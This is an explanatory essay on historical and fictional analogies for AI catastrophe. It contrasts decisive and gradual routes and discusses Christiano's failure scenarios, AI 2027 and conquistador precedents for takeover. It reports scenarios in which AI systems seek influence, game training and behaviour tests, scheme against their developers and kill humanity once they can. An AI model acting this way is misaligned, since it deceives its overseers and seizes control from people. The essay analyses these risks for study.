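# Historical and fictional analogies for AI catastrophe: single event or gradual process

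## What is an AI catastrophe, and what can an analogy tell us about it?

An AI catastrophe is a civilisation-scale disaster that AI systems cause or make possible. In the worst cases, humans die out or survive with no say over anything important. No such disaster has happened, so people describe it through analogies such as the Spanish conquest of Mexico, military coups, monarchs who gradually became figureheads, climate change and *The Terminator*. Unlike climate change, a conquest has an invader and a date. Researchers disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would be one abrupt event or a long accumulation of smaller losses, and a vivid analogy can persuade a listener of one view before anyone has argued for it.

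### Takeover, misalignment and existential catastrophe

An AI takeover is a situation in which AI systems have gained so much power that humans can no longer decide their own future or the world's. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses the term only for cases where AI systems actively seize power. The broader definition suits historical comparison better, because in many historical cases the losing side handed over its power gradually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similarly broad category, "loss of control". It covers both AI systems undermining human control and people passively ceding it, and it includes slow change in which AI systems build up economic, cultural and governmental influence.

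Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss that humans might suffer. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has lost its influence over where civilisation goes. These can occur separately. For example, a comfortable, well-fed population with no say in anything would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales thinks that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative.

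A misaligned AI is a system whose goals conflict with what its makers or users want. Even a minor conflict meets this definition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea, which is no cause for concern. The worrying systems are those that give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that value some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else.

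Many of the stories also assume superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, a 2025 announcement from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes the second case because humanity could survive and still have no future worth having. An AI takeover would not count as an existential catastrophe if humans regained control after ten years and rebuilt, however many people had died.

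### Why some researchers expect AI systems to seek power

Comparisons with conquest need an adversary that wants power, and it is fair to ask why software would want any. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful almost whatever one is trying to do. A robot with the job of fetching coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched it off, so staying on serves the coffee. Money and information would serve nearly any other goal too. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a six-step argument around this idea, with a deadline of 2070:

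1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost power altogether.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

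Thorstad grants that power is useful but denies that much follows from this. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for catastrophic risk must also establish that AI systems would be willing to disempower humanity completely to gain power. Thorstad examines the leading arguments and finds none that shows this.

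Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Using a formal model of an agent making choices in a decision tree, Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but perhaps not much predictive value. Often we can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. So the size of an AI system's advantage affects both whether it could take over and whether it would try.

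### How an analogy works

An argument by analogy lists the features that a target shares with a source case people already know something about, then concludes that the target also has some further feature of the source. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these carried-over features candidate inferences, and they still have to be checked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785, when the philosopher Thomas Reid considered whether other planets have life. If Earth is the source case and Mars is the target, both orbit the sun, turn on an axis, are subject to gravity, and have at least one moon. Since Earth has life, Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets might have it too.

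The list leaves out disanalogies, the differences that weaken the conclusion. Mars is much colder than Earth and has very little air, and both facts affect whether anything could live there. Mars also has two moons to Earth's one, but that difference is irrelevant to the question. Counting similarities and differences is therefore of little use, because they have to be relevant to the conclusion. Philosophers have never found a general rule that separates good analogical arguments from bad ones.

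Reid's caution helps the argument a good deal, because an analogy can show that a claim is worth taking seriously without coming close to showing that it is probably true. Benjamin Franklin treated an analogy as a reason to test a claim before accepting it. In 1749 he listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, noted that pointed metal attracts the laboratory kind, and guessed that it would attract lightning as well. He ended the passage with "Let the experiment be made." We cannot, or at least should not, run a comparable experiment for an AI takeover.

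Without an experiment, probably the best way to test an analogy is to ask, as the philosopher of science Mary Hesse did, whether the features two cases share are causally linked to the further feature we infer from one case to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this test as too strict for a universal rule, since mathematicians use analogies that involve no causes. It is still a good place to start for history and politics.

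*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the argument that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, which do more harm than good, and AI might too. An opponent can deny that governments should regulate cigarettes, but will more often look for a difference, such as that cigarettes are addictive. The person making the argument then has to name the property that justifies regulation, perhaps that the product exposes people to risks they cannot meaningfully consent to. They can then use that property to argue for regulating AI without mentioning cigarettes.

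### Barnett's case against most AI analogies

The researcher Matthijs Maas has catalogued 55 ways of framing AI. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) collected ten comparisons from the debate over AI risk, including an alien species, an octopus and an engineered virus. He objected that people take these comparisons as arguments, and often intend them as arguments, even though they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work.

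Barnett distinguishes three uses of an analogy: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture, and serving as one member of a reference class, a set of past cases that people use to estimate how likely an outcome is. The first two are fine for teaching or storytelling, but they aren't evidence. For example, explaining clearly what misalignment would be doesn't show that any system is misaligned. The third can be evidence, but Barnett considers it weak until someone has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that support the opposite conclusion.

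The main example comes from a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, repeated a comparison from a podcast about art, that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be very cute but could still tear your face off when it grows up. Cotra added that primatologists have raised chimps at home for years, and then one day a chimp got frightened and killed the person who had raised it. Barnett asks why she didn't compare AI to a golden retriever instead. Cotra had given no reason for choosing a chimpanzee, and a golden retriever would have supported the opposite conclusion.

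Cotra gave a reason for comparing AI to animals rather than tools. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people who aren't worried think of AI as a tool that humans designed, and Cotra offered Google Maps as an example. Cotra said that programmers wrote Google Maps, whereas developers get AI systems out of a search process whose results they don't understand, which feels more like breeding or raising an animal. But people bred golden retrievers, not chimpanzees, to behave well around the house. AI developers also select for behaviour they like, so the dog is arguably the closer match on this point.

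The dog analogy also has problems. Humans have domesticated only a small fraction of species, and each domestication took many generations, with no deadline. Asking Hesse's question about either animal leads to the question of whether rewarding good behaviour during training produces an AI system that keeps behaving well in new situations, or one that behaves well only while the rewards last. People can study that directly, and neither analogy will settle it.

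### What the commenters said back

Chris Leong defended the chimpanzee analogy in the comments under Barnett's post. Leong argued that many people assume kind treatment and good parenting will produce a moral AI, as they often do with a child, and that the analogy is a reminder that the results of an upbringing also depend on the nature of what is being raised. Barnett agreed that the analogy shows misalignment is possible, but said it can't show that misalignment is likely, and asked for evidence that a reasonably good training process would fail.

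Leong also thought that giving up analogies would be a losing strategy, because most people need something concrete. It would be better to offer each analogy with a plausible rival and say where AI seems to lie between the two. Leong pointed out that the podcast had done roughly this by bringing in Google Maps. Barnett replied that hardly any thoughtful optimist thinks of AI as Google Maps, so the rival was weak. Both points seem right, and pairing analogies is a good habit provided the second is one the other side would actually choose.

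David Manheim made a more fundamental objection, that Barnett was also "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Barnett had asked for detailed arguments in place of analogies, but had also sketched a future in which AI systems are "born directly into our society", fill roles made for humans, share human concepts and improve step by step while oversight grows. Barnett called this sketch a picture and not an argument, but also a "straightforward extrapolation" of the trends of 2024. Manheim replied that the AI systems in dispute do not exist yet, so everybody is reasoning about them by proxy. The word "straightforward" also contains a hidden comparison to movement in a straight line, which makes steady change seem simpler and safer to predict than exponential growth or a sudden break.

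That objection is fair. Anyone who extends a trend chooses which stretch of the past to use as a model for the future and what shape the continuation should take, and people can make those choices as selectively as they choose animals for an analogy. But a trend comes with measurements, so a forecast based on it can turn out wrong by a particular date, and then its author has to explain why. It is hard to say what would show that the chimpanzee analogy was wrong. Historical cases fall somewhere in between, because historians can check their dates, numbers and causes, but somebody still chose which cases to use.

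### Five questions for any source case

The way to avoid cherry-picking is to ask the same questions about every case, including those that fit the argument. For a loss of human control, five questions cover most of what matters.

1. **Where did the stronger party come from?** An invader arrives with a history and aims of its own. Companies build AI systems, train them largely on human writing and decide when to release them, which gives people chances to inspect and refuse that no invaded country had.

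2. **How large was its advantage?** A modest edge leaves room for luck, allies and resistance. An overwhelming one does not, and on Tarsney's analysis it also makes power-seeking easier to predict.

3. **Did the weaker party depend on it?** People can try to expel an enemy they have no use for. Bales describes a future in which AI systems are already embedded in the economy and the armed forces before any of them reaches for more power. Shutting them down might then hurt the people doing it very badly.

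4. **How fast did events move?** The weaker side needs time to notice what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra gave speed as one reason to fear AI more than the economy, another human creation that nobody fully understands: the economy has so far moved at a human pace.

5. **Could the weaker party reverse the loss?** In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, loss of control means that there is no clear path to regaining it. Some conquered peoples won their independence back, even if it took them centuries. A case like that can illustrate a takeover, but it is poor support for a claim about existential catastrophe, which by definition is permanent.

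## Would the catastrophe be a single event or a gradual process?

The philosopher Toby Ord, author of the 2020 book on existential risk *The Precipice*, thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is merely bad in total. It would be the decisive moment in human history, "the point where we failed". Many well-known stories of AI takeover follow this pattern. A laboratory builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, and soon afterwards humanity has no future.

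Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the conventional view the decisive hypothesis and quotes Ord as an example of it. On this view, superintelligence could cause "abrupt large-scale events" that kill off humanity or damage its potential beyond recovery. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She doesn't estimate how likely either one is, but sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible.

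### From disturbance to collapse

Kasirzadeh explains both hypotheses with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other. She describes a disaster in four stages. First, something disturbs the system, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads, as when one mistaken trade sets off a chain of automated responses in a financial market. Next, the effects grow, as when a failed power station overloads its neighbours or one AI system builds on another's error and enlarges it. Finally, the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

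A decisive catastrophe starts with one disturbance, the creation of a misaligned superintelligence. Its effects reach almost every part of society because almost every part is connected and nothing counteracts them. Predators that multiply run short of prey, which limits their numbers, but a superintelligence that acquires more computing power only gets better at acquiring more.

In an accumulative catastrophe, separate AI systems each disrupt a different cluster of institutions, and the disruptions make each other worse. For example, a government expands AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further. As these loops multiply across the economy, politics and the armed forces, society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disruption does more harm than it would have done earlier.

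The decisive and accumulative routes differ most clearly in their cause. The decisive route starts with one powerful AI system that has a goal of its own, while the accumulative route involves many ordinary systems with no common plan. The routes differ less in speed than their names suggest. Kasirzadeh's example of the decisive route is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It gains computing power, uses that to gain control of infrastructure, and becomes harder to stop with every cycle, which is also a kind of accumulation. The accumulative route, in turn, ends in a sudden collapse.

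### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route to catastrophe with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this world, AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

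In the gradual scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hijack networks of household devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have gone, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance. People who assume they are under constant surveillance censor themselves.

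None of this is yet an existential catastrophe. The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents, which cuts off electricity to billions of people. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, while AI errors that used to be minor now spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

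No AI system in the story seeks power. The harm comes from criminals, governments, companies and faulty software, so a comparison with an invader would be useless. But the ending is weak because the scenario explains in detail how the world collapses and says little about why the survivors could never rebuild. If they could, the disaster would be terrible but not existential.

### Objections to the gradual route

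Kasirzadeh anticipates a version of this criticism, that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any past civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The example supports her claim about how far a crisis can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent, because economies and supply chains recovered.

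She also considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complicated to be useful, since nobody could track thousands of small disruptions and predict their combined effect. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and that recognising it would help people choose what to monitor. That is reasonable as a research plan, but she leaves the early warning signs, the critical thresholds and the methods for calculating combined risk to future work, so the hypothesis can't yet be used to judge how close any society is to collapse.

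Another objection to a gradual catastrophe is that people tend to fight back once a threat has hurt them, so a misaligned AI that could plan ahead would do better to behave well and then strike without warning. This is a good reason to expect a sudden attack from such an AI, but it applies less to the perfect storm, which has no planner and in which each harm has a different culprit.

The philosopher Vredenburgh uses the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to criticise Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of how humanity might survive AI. In one of their stories, technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten anyone, and the danger is over. Vredenburgh replies that this would end only the decisive kind of risk. If the danger comes from using AI everywhere without suitable safeguards, it can keep growing after the technology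 stops improving.

Vredenburgh's example of an accumulative risk, which she also calls "aggregative", is a financial crisis. No single powerful bank causes one. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. For a long time this led to no failures that regulators could react to, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock the system would previously have absorbed could bring it down.

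Her example of a decisive risk is nuclear war, which the few people who control the weapons centrally could start on purpose. Kasirzadeh, however, likens the accumulative route to climate change and the steady build-up of nuclear weapons. The two philosophers can both be right, because countries spend decades building an arsenal that they could use within hours. Whether nuclear catastrophe counts as an event or a process depends on which part of that history one considers.

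### Four dates

The question "event or process?" therefore needs splitting up. Any catastrophe has four dates that matter:

- when the danger starts to build;
- the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the outcome, whether or not anyone has noticed;
- when the main harm falls;
- when people recognise what has happened.

The stages of a catastrophe can be decades apart or fall on the same day, and people can recognise the danger at any stage. For instance, a smoker's danger may start to build at 16. A tumour may become incurable at 58, a doctor may find it at 59, and the patient may die at 60. People who disagree about whether this death was sudden or slow are describing different parts of the same illness.

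Ord's "point where we failed" sounds like the point of no return, which could be something as undramatic as a routine committee vote. Kasirzadeh's "abrupt" instead describes how the main harm arrives. So a catastrophe could have a decisive moment in Ord's sense and still unfold slowly, or it could kill everyone in a day after decades of decline.

Ord's view is harder to defend if the point of no return is vague. Vredenburgh, following the philosopher Johanna Thoma, observes that the threshold for serious danger may not be sharp, so one more AI deployment never seems to make the difference. Humanity might then be able to recover in one year but not in a later one, with no single moment of failure in between.

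For prevention, the time between recognising a danger and the point of no return matters most. If people recognise the danger ten years before it becomes irreversible, it matters less that the catastrophe itself would take only an afternoon. People cannot prevent even a slow decline from becoming irreversible if they recognise it a year too late.

### Slow handovers and sudden endings

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways that AI could go wrong. He rejected the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

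In the scenario Paul Christiano called "going out with a whimper", AI makes it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true. As AI systems get better at meeting these targets, meeting them stops giving people what they wanted. Companies make profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces suppress complaints to make the public feel safe. People fix such problems for a while. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to reason about, and the systems that benefit from it resist any large repair.

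In this story the danger builds for years, and the harm has no specific date because it is the loss of influence. The story resembles gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces humans step by step without any coordinated seizure of power. People may never recognize the harm, because they do get richer for a time and experts can argue in good faith about whether AI systems serve the public any worse than shareholders or corrupt officials would.

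Christiano's "Going out with a bang" scenario requires AI systems that seek influence. Training could produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has reason to score well in training, and trainers keep systems that score well. At first, these systems make money for their owners and give sensible policy advice, so people give them more responsibility. At some point society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, and the influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate. Christiano expected the catastrophe to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because such a shock would create the first moment when recovery was impossible.

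The visible catastrophe would then be quick, with one automated system after another failing and frightened people making things worse. The handover that made it possible would have taken much longer. Christiano also gave a reason why recovery would fail, which is missing from the perfect storm analogy. Powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and humans probably could not get rid of them. He added a quieter variant in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that nobody and nothing obeys it.

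AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, has a similar order of events on a much shorter timetable. In 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI systems to do its research. Training rewards success at difficult tasks much more reliably than honesty, and by September the newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned and willing to scheme against the company. In the "race" ending, one of two, the people in charge see worrying evidence about Agent-4 but keep using it because they fear losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor gains the government's trust and helps run a rapidly growing robot economy. In 2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

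In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI doesn't kill people as soon as it gains influence because it still needs them to keep its power stations and chip factories running. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Because it waits until then, the attack is sudden.

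The dates in the table are partly a matter of interpretation, especially the points of no return, which none of these works states exactly.

| Scenario | Danger starts to build | Point of no return | Main harm | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect storm (Kasirzadeh) | Late 2020s, with rapid deployment of AI | Unclear, perhaps only after the blackouts | 2040, in the collapse that follows the blackouts | Separate harms early, the combined danger during the collapse |
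| Whimper (*What failure looks like*) | When AI starts to pursue measurable targets better than people can | Vague | Spread over years | Perhaps never |
| Bang (*What failure looks like*) | When influence-seeking systems become useful | When society cannot recover from many automated failures at once | Soon afterwards, in a rapid cascade | General worry early, certainty during the cascade |
| AI 2027, race ending | 2027 | Probably late 2027 or 2028 | 2030 | A few insiders in 2027, almost everyone else in 2030 |

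In the bang scenario and AI 2027, a slow handover comes before a sudden end, though "slow" means less than three years in AI 2027. The whimper scenario has a slow handover but no sudden end. AI 2027 also shows that people may recognize the danger at different times. A handful of insiders suspect the truth while there is still time to act, but too few people with authority are convinced.

### A worked example

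An example with invented numbers shows how a slow cause can produce a sudden collapse. Suppose that a society's resilience starts at 100 and falls by 4% a year, so that after *n* years it is 100 × 0.96ⁿ. A shock is fatal if it exceeds the remaining resilience.

At the start, the society would easily survive a shock of size 60. After 12 years its resilience is 61.3, and it would barely survive the same shock. After 13 years its resilience is 58.8, and the shock would destroy it. Resilience falls by about 2.5 points in the thirteenth year, less than in any earlier year, and a historian who looked only at the final months would blame the shock.

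Smaller shocks give little warning. A shock of size 30 doesn't become fatal until year 30, so a society that faces only shocks of that size could survive one every year until then and conclude that it was healthy. This is Vredenburgh's point about the banks. If a shock of size 60 has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year after year 13, the fatal shock will arrive about 20 years later on average.

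Year 13 is not necessarily the point of no return. A society that noticed the problem in year 15 could rebuild its resilience before the shock arrived, if it still had the means. But if the decline had also ruined its ability to notice and cooperate on problems, as in the perfect storm, the point of no return might have come years before any shock could be fatal.

In Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, a misaligned superintelligence would be a shock of 100 or more, which is fatal however healthy the society is. In the accumulative hypothesis, a weakened society is destroyed by a shock it could once have survived. The example leaves out the possibility that AI systems both cause the decline and choose when to deliver the shock, as they do in AI 2027.

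### How fast is AI moving?

Christiano's forecasts have become much more urgent. In 2019 he wrote that a fast enough takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI capabilities, would make his expectations look more like the stereotype he was rejecting, with the same problems arising inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he opened a lecture series in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. After such a takeover, he said, anyone who tried to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) quotes the lecture at length in *Driverless*.

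Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went as fast as they could. Both estimates are one expert's judgement rather than the output of a model. They are consistent, because a coin flip over three years averages about 21% a year and Christiano expects much of the risk to come later in the period.

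The evidence about the speed of AI research is better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

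The exact figure is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

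Doubling the pace of research matters a lot for a process that would otherwise take decades. The perfect storm is set in 2040, and at double speed the 14 years of AI progress from 2026 to 2040 would take seven. The storm wouldn't necessarily arrive in 2033, because job losses, distrust and reliance on AI also depend on how quickly people adopt it. Doubling alone also wouldn't produce the scenario in AI 2027, in which OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. That pace requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next one by a large amount.

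Judgement may be one limit on this feedback. Later in November, METR published a further study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI kept improving at work that a computer can check automatically, such as coding, but did worse at open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is similarly hard to check, so human researchers may keep the process closer to their own pace for a while.

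### What "gradual" means when time is short

A three-year handover may feel gradual to the people living through it, who would see new products, factories and treaties arrive one at a time, but it would be shorter than a US presidential term. In the worked example, if the decline is 16% a year instead of 4%, the shock of 60 becomes fatal in year three. The curve has the same shape and the cause is still cumulative, but there is far less time to respond.

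Measuring speed against the time people need to respond is more useful. For practical purposes, a process is gradual if the people who could stop it have time to do so before the point of no return. A ten-year decline could therefore be too fast if stopping it requires a treaty that takes twelve years to negotiate, while a company that can shut a system down in a day could have enough time to stop a two-year decline.

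A recent review gives some idea of response times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. A delay of that length would take up nearly a third of a one-year process but would hardly matter in a 30-year decline.

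Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate that AI companies would need even longer to protect their systems from theft, at least months and possibly six to 12. That work could take as long as the one-year period over which he sees a 10% risk of takeover. Christiano also told Patel that the institutions meant to assess and govern AI risk are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

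### Thresholds, pauses and resilience

Kasirzadeh recommends different policies for the two hypotheses. For a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation: international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers, and a coordinated emergency response. Thresholds and pauses fit this approach, since a regulator can decide in advance which capability should stop a project. They only work if someone detects the capability in time, and the July threshold shows that this can be hard even for a company looking for it.

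She recommends guarding against an accumulative catastrophe with a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She proposes a tiered system, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and distributed monitoring of everything else. She argues that because separate frameworks now deal with social harms, such as disinformation, and catastrophic risks, nobody is responsible for noticing when social harms are turning into catastrophic risks.

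Vredenburgh suggests borrowing the stress test, in which a central bank works out how a sudden shock would affect banks' ability to meet their obligations. Such a test can reveal weaknesses before an accident happens. A comparable test for AI might disconnect a hospital or a payments network from its AI systems for a day to see what still works. This would measure resilience directly instead of inferring it from the shocks a society has survived.

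Waiting for an accident to persuade people is a poor plan for either kind of catastrophe. Vredenburgh argues that a weakening system may have no serious accidents until it is close to collapse. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano similarly argues that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that frightens them into action. The plan also has a moral problem, because a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope that an accident would build support for a ban would be using the victims as a means to an end.

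Rules that judge one decision at a time have a similar weakness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of a thousand AI deployments independently adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considered them separately might approve every one, because each would bring real benefits at a tiny risk. Together they would create a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh makes this argument about the precautionary principle, which holds that decision-makers should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. The principle leaves open whether to apply it to each deployment or to all of them together, and that choice can determine whether it supports caution. She notes that the same problem affects decisive risks, since each slightly more advanced system may add only a little to the chance of disaster.

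The policies also depend on each other. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, while their security is poor, though he admits that few people share this view. He argues that if a company later paused for safety, thieves could steal its models or methods and carry on without it. So a country that wants to be able to pause in an emergency has to invest in security beforehand. A pause also doesn't repair existing damage, although it stops things getting worse. If the society in the worked example halts its decline after eight years, its resilience stays at 72, which is enough for a shock of 60 but not for one of 80.

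Monitoring has a more serious limitation if some AI systems are seeking influence. Sector-by-sector checks work well for harms that nobody planned, like those in the perfect storm. But Christiano warned that a system seeking influence would try to pass any test of good behaviour, and that humans might have to automate the monitoring to keep up, which would expose the monitors to the same problem. A long record of good results could then mean either that the systems are safe or that they have learned what the inspectors look for.

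## What do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show?

In the first half of the 1500s, small Spanish forces brought down the two largest empires in the Americas, and Portuguese forces of about a thousand men seized some of the most valuable ports on the Indian Ocean. Both the Spanish and the Portuguese started with a tiny fraction of the people and wealth of the societies they attacked. Some writers on AI therefore treat these conquests as evidence that a misaligned AI could take over the world from a similarly weak position.

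Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) gives the fullest version of this argument. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, says in the post that he is not a historian and that the cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

### More power than everyone else combined?

Kokotajlo was answering an argument he had heard from several people, including Paul Christiano. A new AI would probably start out in a laboratory, with little money and no army. According to the argument, it would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over, and therefore god-like intelligence or technology. In one version, the example is China, which is far more capable than any individual and still can't conquer the world.

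Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gave only a 40% chance that misaligned AI systems would go on to disempower humanity if they had already sought power and done more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Someone who thinks a small force can grow into a dominant one should probably give a higher number.

Kokotajlo concludes that a tiny army can now and then take over whole regions within a few years, even when it has very few resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, little knowledge of the place it is invading, and members who are fighting each other.

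### Three campaigns

Kokotajlo took his original account from Wikipedia. The troop numbers below are his and are rough, especially for the native armies. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books by historians of the Spanish conquests. These historians differ from Kokotajlo more about who did the conquering than about the main events.

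Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Kokotajlo says he landed in Yucatán that April, but by then he had moved on to the coast near modern Veracruz. Some of the peoples he met on the way inland fought him, and others joined him because they resented Aztec rule. On 8 November, according to *Meksikon valloituksen myytinmurtoa* (2019), a Finnish review of a book about the encounter, he met the Aztec ruler Moctezuma on a causeway into Tenochtitlan, an island capital of perhaps 200,000 people. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage.

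Cortés's expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own soon landed to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. In mid-1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, and Cortés took shelter in Tlaxcala, a rival city whose people became his most important allies. Smallpox then swept through the region. When the final assault began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The city fell that August.

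**Francisco Pizarro** entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was much larger than the Aztecs', but it had just been through an epidemic and a civil war. Pizarro invited the victorious emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. After killing him in 1533, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, until he rebelled. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves and did not fully control the region until 1572.

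**Afonso de Albuquerque** helped the Portuguese king draw up a plan in 1506 to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut competitors out of its trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. No epidemic helped him. He attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513 but failed to take it, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in saying that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513.

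### What the troop numbers show

Kokotajlo writes that Cortés landed with about a thousandth of Tenochtitlan's troops, but his own figures put the ratio between 1/600 and 1/160. A claim in the discussion of his later talk, that the conquistadors beat empires "four orders of magnitude" bigger, holds only if the conquistadors' soldiers are compared with the empires' whole populations. Even with these corrections, Cortés's 500 men would have seemed very unlikely to win.

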